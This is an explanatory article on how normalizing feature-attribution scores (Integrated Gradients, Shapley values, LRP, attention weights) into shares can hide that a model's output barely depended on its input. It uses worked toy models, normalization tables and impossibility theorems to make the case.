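# How normalized attribution scores can hide that a model ignored its inputs

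## Attribution scores and the three ways they are made to add up

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, such as a word or a patch of an image, a score for how much it contributed to that output. Engineers use these scores to find out why a model made a mistake, to look for bias, and to check whether an answer is based on the text or image that came with the question. Many popular methods fix the total of the scores, and users often convert the scores into percentages afterwards. The percentages add up to 100 whether the output depended heavily on the input or hardly at all, so the two cases can look alike. Recognizing when this happens requires knowing which total a method fixes and what it means for a model to ignore its input.

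### A prompt, its logits and a baseline

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. *Week 7*, a Bau Lab course page on attribution, uses the prompt "The capital of France is". The expected next token is "Paris". Most current language models are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). At its last step, a transformer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 11 for "Paris", 8 for "Lyon" and 7 for "located", their probabilities would be about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. (All figures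 for this prompt are illustrative.) Adding 100 to every logit would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

An attribution method explains one number. For a language model, this is usually the logit or probability of one chosen token. Here it is the logit of 11 for "Paris". We write f(x) for the number being explained, where x is the prompt.

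To judge what a word contributed, one also has to decide what would replace it. Most methods therefore compare the real input with a baseline, a reference input such as an empty or masked prompt. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify the baseline by arguing that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For images they use a black picture. For text they set every embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, to zero. They acknowledge that an all-zero embedding corresponds to no real text, but training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a fair stand-in for a word of no importance. Bau Lab lists other options, including padding tokens, mask tokens, an average embedding and random text.

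The choice of baseline matters even for a model that only multiplies two numbers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, set both inputs to 1, so the output is 1. Measured from a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets a score of ½. Measured from (1, 0), the second input gets a score of 1 and the first gets 0. Both results are valid because each score is relative to its baseline.

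### Four kinds of score

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, starts from the gradient, which is the slope of the output as one input number changes slightly. The slope at the input itself can mislead. Imagine an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, yet the input plainly made a difference. Integrated Gradients avoids this by moving in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x and averaging the slopes met on the way:

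IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The factor in front of the integral is how far input i moves from its baseline value. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to that input along the path from the baseline (α = 0) to the real input (α = 1). In the flat-topped example, the input moves by 2 and the average slope is ½, so the score is 1, which is the full change in the output. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps. A token's score is the sum of the scores for its embedding's coordinates.

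Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Suppose "The", "of" and "is" stay in place while "capital" and "France" can each be present or blank. Let the logit of "Paris" be 2 with both words blank, 3 with "capital" alone, 6 with "France" alone and 11 with both. If "capital" arrives first it adds 1, and if it arrives after "France" it adds 5, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. "France" adds 4 or 8, and its value is 6. For n parts the formula is

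φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of parts that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of parts in the set. The second bracket is what i adds to that set. The first is the probability that exactly the parts in S come before i in a random order. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ sets, which is hopeless for a long prompt, so software estimates the values from samples.

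The two scores in the example sum to 9, but the logit is 11. The remaining 2 is the output with both words blank. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) make this a constant term, φ₀ = f(∅), that belongs to no feature, and require that φ₀ plus all the scores equal the output. In SHAP, their widely used version of the method, φ₀ is the model's average prediction when none of the input's features is known.

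Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, take the output f(x) itself as the relevance of the last neuron and pass it back, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. In their basic rule a neuron j with relevance Rⱼ divides it among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

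Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j, and zⱼ is the total that j received. If j has a relevance of 6 and received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, it passes 4.5 back to the first and 1.5 to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer down to the inputs, which is called the principle of conservation.

Most neurons also add a bias, a constant that doesn't depend on the inputs. If neuron j has a bias of 1, zⱼ becomes 5. The two feeding neurons then get 3.6 and 1.2, and the other 1.2 goes to the bias. A stabilizer, a small number that keeps the rule from dividing by almost zero, absorbs a little more. Bach and colleagues let users spread the bias's share over the inputs, and in their example of a simple linear classifier they divide it equally. The inputs' scores can therefore come partly from a constant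 that no input influenced.

Attention weights are the odd ones out, since they are numbers that the transformer computes anyway while it works. At each position the model forms a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position it may draw on. It then mixes the value vectors of those positions in the resulting proportions. Vaswani and colleagues write this as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

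with Q, K and V for the queries, keys and values and dₖ for the length of a key. The softmax part is the set of attention weights. At the final "is" of the prompt, one such set might be 0.50 on "The", 0.10 on "capital", 0.05 on "of", 0.30 on "France" and 0.05 on "is" itself. A transformer has many sets, because every layer contains several attention heads that do this side by side (eight in the original base model). The paper mentions as a side benefit that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and reading the weights as importance scores is an obvious next step. They involve no baseline. Nor do they involve the token under study: the weights at "is" are the same whether one asks about "Paris" or "Lyon".

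### Three different totals

People often say of all these methods that the scores "add up". They add up to different things.

Completeness is the property that the scores sum to the output on the real input minus the output on the baseline:

Σ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

For Shapley values, this property is usually called efficiency, a term from the theory of sharing costs and gains, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) points out. Integrated Gradients has the property because the slopes along a path, added up over all inputs, must equal the rise in output from the path's start to its end. Shapley values have it because, whatever order the inputs are added in, the successive changes in output sum to the total change from the empty input to the full one. DeepLIFT, a backward method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, also has it. When there is a collection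 of baselines instead of one, the mean output over the collection replaces f(x′).

Completeness determines what the attribution scores add up to, but not how that total is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, while the Shapley calculation assigns ½ to each. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one over the other "somewhat subjective".

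LRP aims at another total, the output itself:

Σ Rᵢ = f(x)

In the running example, a complete method distributes 9 over "capital" and "France", while LRP distributes 11 over the prompt. Distributing all of f(x), as LRP does, made sense for the classifiers Bach and colleagues had in mind. Their classifier answers "present" above zero and "absent" below it, so zero is the point of greatest uncertainty and f(x) is already a distance from it. A single token's logit has no such natural zero, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged.

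The two totals, f(x) and f(x) − f(x′), are equal when the output on the baseline is zero, which is probably why they are so often confused. Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with all reference activations set to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that readers can treat the scores as dividing up the output and ignore the baseline. Sarpong and Commey define completeness as scores summing to f(x) − f(x′), but when they derive from conservation that the input scores sum to f(x), they count that as completeness too. They are more careful about FullGrad, a gradient method that adds in the contributions of the biases, and note that its scores sum to f(x) rather than f(x) − f(x′).

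The difference is clearest for a model that gives the same output c for every input. A complete method's scores sum to zero, while a method whose scores must sum to the output has to divide c among the inputs, even though none of them had any effect. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) use this case in a short proof that no method can always sum to the output and also always give zero to inputs that have no effect. Shapley values with their constant term avoid this problem because they assign c to φ₀ and zero to the inputs.

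How well LRP keeps its total in a transformer depends on the rules it uses. In *What is relevant in a text document?*, relevance scores for text add up to the classifier's score, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) states the same property for language models, with the logit as the total in each layer. But attention and the layers that rescale activations do not fit the simple proportional rule, and each variant of LRP handles them differently. In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), the total from an adapted LRP came much closer to the output score than the total from gradient × input, which multiplies each input by its slope, though small gaps remained, probably because of biases. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that on vision transformers AttnLRP retained 0.29 of the relevance, while CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as fixed, retained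 0.82. LRP scores therefore add up by construction only under particular sets of rules, so the sum is worth checking when LRP is applied to a transformer.

The third total is one. Attention weights have it from the start, because softmax divides by the sum. (The softmax at the end of the model does the same to the next-token probabilities, but those sum to one over the vocabulary, and attention weights sum to one over positions in the text.) The other methods reach it only through normalization, which means dividing each score by the total, or by the total of the absolute values when some scores are negative:

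sᵢ = aᵢ / Σ aⱼ  or  sᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σ |aⱼ|

Each score becomes a share of the total, so the Shapley values of 3 and 6 become 33% and 67%, and their total of 9 is no longer visible.

| Method | Sum of the raw scores | Sum of one |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | f(x) − f(x′), by construction | after rescaling |
| Shapley values | f(x) − f(∅), by construction; f(x) if one counts the constant term | after rescaling |
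| DeepLIFT | f(x) − f(x′), by construction | after rescaling |
| LRP | f(x), less what biases, stabilizers and some attention rules absorb | after rescaling |
| FullGrad | f(x), by construction | after rescaling |
| Gradient × input | no fixed total, unless the model is linear | after rescaling |
| Attention weights | 1 for each head and position | by construction |

### Why researchers wanted fixed totals

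Completeness came from economics, where the shares of a cost must add up to the total. Integrated Gradients is mathematically the same as the Aumann–Shapley rule for dividing the cost of a project among participants with different demands. Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They think it is most useful when the output's numerical value matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. A customer whose premium is 200 above the reference can then see which inputs account for the full 200. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) similarly describes each score as a portion of the change in the output. Completeness also gives scores a unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that it "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign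 of attributions". For example, a Shapley value of 6 for "France" means that the word contributes six logits in favor of "Paris", while a value of −6 would mean that it contributes six logits against "Paris".

Rescaling attribution scores to sum to one makes them easier to compare. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) studied how much a translation model draws on the source sentence and how much on the prefix, the part of the translation it has already written. They applied LRP to the logit of the model's top choice. Because that logit varies from one word to the next, they set the total to one for every prediction, so that the shares of source and prefix can be followed through a sentence or compared between models. The source's share shrinks as the translation grows, so for one analysis they also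 divided each source token's score by the source's total at that step, to compare source positions on equal terms. They regard measuring proportions as the advantage of LRP over methods that yield only "an abstract quantity" of importance.

Percentages are also easy to read, and researchers used them early on. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3%. A chemist can understand these figures without knowing the network's typical score.

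### What it means to ignore an input

"The model ignored its input" can describe three situations, and different comparisons bring them to light.

The output may come from the prior, which is what the model tends to produce before it takes the particular input into account. Paris is among the capitals that people write about most, so a model might well continue "The capital of ___" with "is Paris". If "Paris" stays highly probable whatever country the prompt names, the output is prior-driven, though it happens to be correct for France. Replacing the whole informative part of the prompt reveals this. The resulting change in the output is the total effect, which is small here.

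A model can also ignore one part of its input while depending heavily on another. The standard example is in translation, where Voita and colleagues cite earlier descriptions of a failure in which "the decoder ignores context from the encoder" and the model continues writing fluent text from its own prefix without using the source sentence. The output still depends heavily on the input as a whole, because a different prefix would change it. A model can likewise ignore an image or a document that a user attaches to a question. A withheld-input test checks for this directly by running the model again without the source, document or image and comparing the outputs.

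In the last situation, which is easier to miss, the presence of a text matters but its content does not. Suppose a user puts an encyclopedia paragraph in front of the prompt and the logit of "Paris" rises from 4 to 11, but a paragraph about beekeeping also raises it to 11. Withholding the paragraph has a large effect, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model used what the paragraph says. Swapping it for other paragraphs has no effect. This is input-insensitivity, which means that the output hardly changes when one exchanges the input for others from a stated set. The total that a complete method assigns to the paragraph's words therefore depends on the baseline. Their scores add up to 7 logits if the baseline leaves the paragraph's space empty, and to 0 if the baseline is the beekeeping paragraph.

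## A worked example of what dividing by the total removes

Four invented models illustrate what a share leaves out. Each reads a three-word review, one token per word, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the review is positive. The attributions explain the logit of "yes", measured against an empty prompt as the baseline. The logit of "no" stays at 0, so a "yes" logit of 4.0 corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.982. Models A, B and C read "brilliant moving film", model D reads "brilliant boring film", and all four give "yes" a logit of 4.0.

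| Model | Logit on the empty prompt | Complete scores of the three words | Total | Shares of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.4, 1.2, 0.4 | 4.0 | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| B | 3.996 | 0.0024, 0.0012, 0.0004 | 0.004 | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| C | 0 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 4.0 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| D | 3.99 | 2.00, −1.99, 0 | 0.01 | 20,000%, −19,900%, 0% |

### The same shares from effects a thousand times smaller

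Model A gives a probability of 0.5 on the empty prompt, and the review raises it to 0.982. Model B gives 0.98194 on the empty prompt, and the review raises it by only 0.00007. In both models, the amount a word adds doesn't depend on which other words are present, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give identical scores, and the example works the same way with either method.

The raw scores distinguish the two models, because completeness forces them to sum to 4.0 for A and 0.004 for B. Dividing by the total removes this difference. For "brilliant", 2.4 / 4.0 and 0.0024 / 0.004 are both 0.6, and the shares for the other two words also match. A developer who sees the shares next to the answer and its probability sees the same display for both models, although B would have said "yes" with almost the same confidence to an empty prompt.

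### Where the constant can go

Most of B's logit is the constant 3.996, which does not depend on the words. A complete method leaves this constant out of the words' scores, and SHAP reports it as a separate term. If the scores must instead sum to the full logit, they have to include the constant, but a list with one score per word has no separate entry for it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) point out in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that a linear model with D inputs has D weights and one constant, and that D scores cannot summarize these D + 1 numbers. B has three words, so three scores would have to summarize four numbers.

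One solution is to divide the constant equally, as Bach and colleagues do for a linear classifier. Each word of B then receives 3.996 / 3 = 1.332 on top of its own effect, and the scores become 1.3344, 1.3332 and 1.3324. They sum to 4.0, like A's, and don't show that the review barely affected the output. Their near-equality is at most a hint, since a model could really give three words equal weight.

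Voita and colleagues approximated a transformer's attention softmax, layer normalization and residual connections each as a slope plus a constant, and divided the constant equally among the incoming neurons. They then set the total for each prediction to one. Readers cannot tell from the resulting source and prefix shares how much came from these constants.

Splitting the constant in proportion to the words' own effects does more damage. Bach and colleagues also write down this formula, with cᵢ for the effect of input i:

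Rᵢ = f(x) × |cᵢ| / Σ |cⱼ|

For B, the formula gives 4.0 × 0.6, 4.0 × 0.3 and 4.0 × 0.1, or 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4. These are exactly A's raw scores, so even before normalization, B's scores are useless as a measure of size. Bach and colleagues offered the formula as a warning that conservation doesn't guarantee a unique or meaningful answer. Their own objection was that the formula gives every input the same sign as the output, so no word can ever count against the output.

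A later method, *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023), gets close to the same result more carefully. It tracks how much of each internal vector comes from each token. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues found that the token scores no longer added up to the logits if they dropped the network's biases, so they divided each bias vector among the tokens, weighting each token by the absolute dot product of its contribution with the bias. If the vectors are single numbers, as in B, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the scores again come out as 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4. In a real network the weights also depend on direction, so the match is looser. DecompX did better than earlier gradient-based and vector-based methods on standard faithfulness tests. Its treatment of biases may well be a good way to find the important tokens, but it is a poor way to find out whether any token was important.

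The basic rule of LRP avoids the problem because it lets the bias keep its part of the relevance and so doesn't conserve relevance across the inputs, as Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) also note in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. The words of B then receive a total of 4.0 × (1 − 3.996 / 4.0) = 0.004. The gap between 0.004 and 4.0 is the most useful number in the calculation, even though it looks like a defect, because it shows how much of the score came from the bias.

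Other methods give the constant its own term. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) splits a language model's logits into one term per token and a "bias-like" term for whatever is hard to assign to any position. Srinivas and Fleuret likewise write a network's output as an input part plus a bias part, which for B would be 0.004 and 3.996. But the FullGrad map they use to visualize the result loses this proportion again, because they take absolute values and rescale the input map and each bias map to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

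A separate bias entry can also be misread, because a network's biases can contribute a lot to an output that the input still controls. For the flat-topped output used earlier to explain why Integrated Gradients averages slopes, Srinivas and Fleuret's method assigns the whole output of 1 to a bias and nothing to the input, even though setting the input to 0 would reduce the output to 0. In B, the bias part equals the output on the empty prompt only because the model is linear.

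Components that read the input can also behave like constants. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) pass credit for a logit backwards through a transformer, leaving out the bias parameters. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences that mention two people, repeat one of the names and call for the other as the next word, and on control sentences with no repeated name. Earlier intervention experiments had identified the attention heads that do this task. In layers 2 to 6, those heads appeared among the sources of credit 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control sentences. Components in layer 0 received high credit on both sets, with little difference between them. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer 0 acts like a bias term, but they could see this only by comparing the two sets, and they had no matching controls for a second task.

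### A large total when the words do not matter

Model C gives a logit of 0 for an empty prompt and 4.0 for any text. Whatever order the words are added in, the first adds 4.0 and the others add nothing, so each of the three words has a Shapley value of 4/3. These scores are large, unnormalized and complete, meaning they sum to the full 4.0 change in logit, but they would be the same for "terrible dull film".

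Following the usual advice on baselines more closely would not have helped. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that has an output near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. They added the second condition because a picture with tiny, carefully designed changes can score zero for "elephant", and attributions computed against it would partly reflect those changes. C's empty prompt meets both conditions. As with the beekeeping paragraph, the total of 4.0 is correct when the baseline is no text, but it would be 0 if the baseline were a different review.

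A jump like C's is plausible. Sarpong and Commey point out that a straight path from an all-zero baseline can start far outside the range of the training data, where the model extrapolates and training did not constrain its slopes. An empty prompt may likewise be an unusual input for a model that has always seen text, and the output may reflect little more than the input's unfamiliarity.

Occlusion removes one word at a time, usually by setting its embedding to zero, and records how far the output falls. For C, all three occlusion scores are zero because the two remaining words are still text. But a model that checks for the word "brilliant" would also give zero for each occurrence if the word appeared twice, so zero occlusion scores do not prove that content is irrelevant either.

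C also closely resembles B after an equal split of the constant, with about 1.33 logits for every word in both. Withholding the review would lower C's probability from 0.982 to 0.5 but would not change B's.

### Effects that cancel

In model D, "brilliant" adds 2.00, "boring" subtracts 1.99 and "film" does nothing. The total is 0.01, close to B's, and removing the whole review would hardly change the answer. But "brilliant" and "boring" each have a large effect. Without "brilliant" the logit would be 2.00 and the probability 0.881; without "boring" they would be 5.99 and 0.9975. A small total can therefore mean either that the input had no effect or that it had large effects in opposite directions. Here the individual raw scores show that the effects were large and opposite.

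Normalization has to choose a divisor, and for D the choice changes everything:

| What happens to D's scores | Brilliant | Boring | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the signed total, 0.01 | 20,000% | −19,900% | 0% |
| Take absolute values and divide by their total, 3.99 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Set negative scores to zero and divide by the rest, 2.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Keep the signs and divide by the positive total, 2.00 | 100% | −99.5% | 0% |

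Signed shares sum to 100%, but they can hardly be read as parts of a whole. They are also unstable. If "boring" scored −2.01, the total would be −0.01, and the shares would become −20,000% for "brilliant" and 20,100% for "boring". A change of 0.02 logits would make "brilliant" look like the strongest evidence against "yes" instead of the strongest evidence for it.

Absolute shares are stable and easy to read, but they hide that the two words have opposite effects. A model in which "brilliant" added 2.00 and "boring" added 1.99 would have exactly the same shares. Absolute shares also don't show how large the effects are. If D's effects were a thousand times smaller, "brilliant" would still have a 50.1% share.

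*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the normalization in the third row of the table. It scores how much each patch of an image contributes to the match between the image and a sentence, discards the negative scores as unreliable, and rescales the rest to sum to one. This worked best in a comparison that included normalizations that keep the negative information, so it is a reasonable choice for predicting where people look. For D, it would remove every sign that the review contained a criticism. The fourth option, which Chen and colleagues use for their token scores, keeps the criticism visible.

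Cancellation becomes worse when a method divides by a signed total at every layer. Chen and colleagues describe how the shares then grow without bound and compound on the way back, until a handful of paths have scores far larger than the logit could justify. With D's numbers, one unit of credit would turn into 200 after one such division and 40,000 after two. Their remedy is a floor under the divisor. With rⱼ for the signed contributions, they divide by

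sign(Σ rⱼ) × max(|Σ rⱼ|, 0.8 × Σ |rⱼ|)

For D the floor is 0.8 × 3.99 = 3.192, and the shares become 62.7% and −62.3%. The shares are a sensible size again, but conservation no longer holds. They sum to 0.3%, so nearly all the credit disappears at this step. That seems the right tradeoff, since a method cannot both pass on the full total and keep the shares moderate when the contributions almost cancel.

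Scores can cancel across prompts as well as within one. If "boring" added 2.00 in half of a set of reviews and subtracted 2.00 in the other half, its average score would be zero. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sums attributions between parts of a language model over a whole dataset. Because positive and negative attributions can cancel in that sum, it also computes a version that measures total magnitude regardless of sign.

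### How estimation error becomes shares

So far the scores have been exact. In practice most are estimates, and taking absolute values turns their errors into apparent importance. Suppose that every one of n tokens has a true score of zero and that its estimate has a normally distributed error ε with mean zero and standard deviation s. Positive and negative errors are equally likely, so the average absolute error is twice the integral over the positive half:

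E|ε| = 2 × ∫₀^∞ t × e^(−t²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) dt = s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8s

Over n tokens, the absolute scores therefore sum to about 0.8ns on average. If the errors are independent, the signed sum is much smaller, typically around s√n, because positive and negative errors offset each other. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01 logits per token, the signed total would be around 0.3 and the absolute total about 8, which is twice A's absolute total even though the prompt had no effect.

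After normalization, the 8 becomes 100%. The shares also look far from uniform. The largest of 1,000 such errors is usually around 3.4s, more than four times the average absolute error, so a few words would stand out on a colored map of the prompt. Dividing by the largest score instead of by the total would make them stand out even more, because the token with the largest error would get a score of 1. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes dividing by the maximum because the maximum of a normal sample grows with sample size, which adds variance when comparing attribution maps.

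Real but tiny effects disappear in the same way. Suppose the errors on the three words are 0.006, −0.011 and 0.003. A's absolute shares barely change, to 60.2%, 29.7% and 10.1%. B's scores become 0.0084, −0.0098 and 0.0034, and its absolute shares become 39%, 45% and 16%, so the second word now has a larger share than the first. Without the raw scores, a reader can't tell that A's shares are accurate to a fraction of a percentage point while B's are mostly noise.

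The size of s depends on the method and the model. Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values by adding the tokens in random orders and averaging what each one adds. It makes no error for A and B, because each word adds the same amount in every order. Errors appear when the tokens interact, as they do in C. If C is given a text of 100 tokens, each with a true Shapley value of 0.04, and we sample 100 orders, each order assigns the whole 4.0 to whichever token comes first. About 37 tokens will never come first and will get a score of zero, while about two will get at least four times their true value. A reader would think the model relies on some words and ignores others.

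Checking the sum does not catch this. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend verifying that the scores roughly add up to f(x) − f(x′) and using more integration steps if they do not, which is good advice for Integrated Gradients. But in permutation sampling, the scores add up exactly in every order, however few orders one samples. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, also imposes the correct sum as a constraint. More samples help, but slowly. Sarpong and Commey report that the variance of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so reducing the typical error tenfold takes a hundred times as many.

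### Shares do not change when every effect is scaled

Researchers often want differences in scale to disappear. Attribution methods produce scores in different ranges, and *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* accepts that comparing them takes some kind of normalization, provided it does not destroy information in the scores. What division by the total destroys is easy to state. Multiply every score by the same positive number c, and c cancels:

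c aᵢ / Σ c aⱼ = aᵢ / Σ aⱼ

The same holds for any divisor that scales with the scores, including the absolute total, the positive total, the largest score and the floor that Chen and colleagues use. It does not hold for a divisor computed from something other than the scores. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, for example, divides by how often the source component matters and by the target's typical activation. If those two quantities are fixed, making an attribution a thousand times smaller also makes its normalized score a thousand times smaller.

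B's scores are A's scores multiplied by c = 0.001, so every statistic computed from the shares is the same for both models, including the ranking of the words and the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread, which is about 1.30 bits. The size of the scores cannot be recovered from the shares, because the same 60%, 30% and 10% come from a total of 4.0 for A and 0.004 for B. Adding the final logit does not help, because it is 4.0 in both cases. Reporting a size next to the shares does help. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the mean absolute score as well as the fraction of attribution that comes from the input, and the mean absolute score would be 1.33 for A and 0.00133 for B.

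## What the theorems on completeness prove

Keeping the raw scores avoids the loss that comes from dividing by the total, but several theorems show that complete raw scores have limits too. A complete method compares the real input with a baseline, and the theorems prove that this comparison may reveal nothing about what would happen if the input changed a little. People sometimes cite these theorems as proof that attribution does not work, but they do not prove a claim that broad.

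### Opposite models with the same scores

The best-known result comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to any method that is complete and linear, which includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of the scores for each function. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, every feature's score is then the score of its own function. (This also relies on the rule that a feature gets zero from a function that does not use it, which both methods follow.)

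Suppose a loan applicant earns 40,000, the baseline income is 20,000, and three models evaluate the application. Each model's output changes linearly between the incomes in the table.

| Model | Output at 20,000 | At 30,000 | At 40,000 | At 50,000 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value of income is the output at 40,000 minus the output at 20,000, which is 0 for all three models. Integrated Gradients also gives 0, because the slopes between 20,000 and 40,000 cancel. But earning 10,000 more would help the applicant under the rising model and hurt them under the falling one, while the constant model ignores income. The same problem can occur with nonzero scores. If the rising and falling models both gave −5 at 20,000, income would score 5 in both, but a raise would still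 move their outputs in opposite directions.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of scores as a hypothesis test. Someone sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as income increases from 40,000. The test's sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "rising" for any rising model in the class, and its specificity is its lowest probability of answering "falling" for any falling one. A person who ignores the scores and answers "rising" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. The theorem states that no test based on the scores can beat this:

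sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The proof constructs a pair of models like the ones in the table:

1. Pick the two behaviors to tell apart, and write a function of one feature for each, so far only for values close to the real input.
2. Extend both functions to values further away, so that each one's average over the baseline equals its value at the real input. The model class must be rich enough to contain such functions, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighborhood in question. Piecewise linear functions are enough, so neural networks qualify easily.
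3. Completeness now makes each total zero. Since each function uses one feature, all of its scores are zero.
4. Any test sees the same scores for both models and answers "rising" with the same probability p. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

The same argument works for "flat" and "steep" behaviors in place of "rising" and "falling" ones. It then covers the search for spurious features, where the question is whether a model reacts to something it should ignore. Bilodeau and colleagues also apply their results to algorithmic recourse, which means finding out what a person could change to get a better decision. Reporting the outputs next to the scores would not help the test distinguish the rising model from the falling one, because their outputs match at both the baseline and the real input.

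### Worst cases and trained networks

In the lending example with a score of 5, income is clearly important in one sense, since moving it from 20,000 to 40,000 raises the output by 5. The score does not show how a small change from 40,000 would affect the output. Taimeskhanov and Garreau therefore overstate the theorem when they take it to mean that, under very general assumptions, one cannot conclude from a large positive score that a feature is important.

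Sensitivity and specificity are also minimums over every model in the class. A single pair of models can bring their sum down to 1, even if training rarely produces such a pair. A test could therefore fail this standard and still be right about most of the models people train. The theorem shows that completeness and linearity do not guarantee success, but it does not show that Integrated Gradients performs at chance on a typical network.

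Another limit is that the proof is for features that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the result extends to discrete inputs but do not prove it. For Shapley values of words the extension seems straightforward. With a blank as the baseline, the scores depend only on the outputs with each word present or blank, so they cannot reflect what the model would do with a different word. (Model C, which gives the same logit for any review, has this problem.)

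How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how sharply trained models bend between the baseline and the input. A result by Taimeskhanov and Garreau bears on this. They consider methods that are complete and linear, give zero to features without any effect, and change only a little when the model's outputs change a little. For a smooth model, the scores of such a method are close to each feature's slope times its distance from the baseline. The remaining error is at most

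(L × d / 2) × M

where d is the number of features, L measures how strongly the scores react to changes in the outputs, and M is the model's greatest curvature. For a perfectly linear model M is zero, and one can read the local slope directly from the score. So for nearly linear models, complete scores do reveal local behavior, and Bilodeau's theorem does not apply because the class is no longer rich enough. The lending models escape this bound because their slopes reverse halfway.

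The bound is of little use for real networks. Many of them use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network's output has sharp corners. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing the corners first, but as the smooth version gets closer to the real network, its curvature increases and M grows without limit. Experiments are therefore still needed to determine whether trained networks resemble the worst case.

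### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that once someone has defined the task concretely, running the model many times can work better than attribution. In the lending example, the task might be to find out whether any income between 40,000 and 50,000 brings the output above 0. One draws incomes at random from this range, runs the model on each, and answers "yes" if any output is positive. A "yes" is always correct, so the specificity is 1.

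A "no" can be wrong if the draws miss a narrow peak. To rule this out, one has to assume a limit on how fast the output changes. Suppose that the highest output in the range is 1 and that the output changes by at most 0.2 per 1,000 of income. It must then be positive over at least 5,000 of the 10,000 in the range, even if the peak lies at the edge. Each draw has at least an even chance of landing there, and seven draws all miss with a probability of at most 1 in 128. In general, for a peak of height h above the threshold, a range of width W and a greatest slope of K, the probability that n draws all miss is at most

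(1 − h / (K × W))ⁿ

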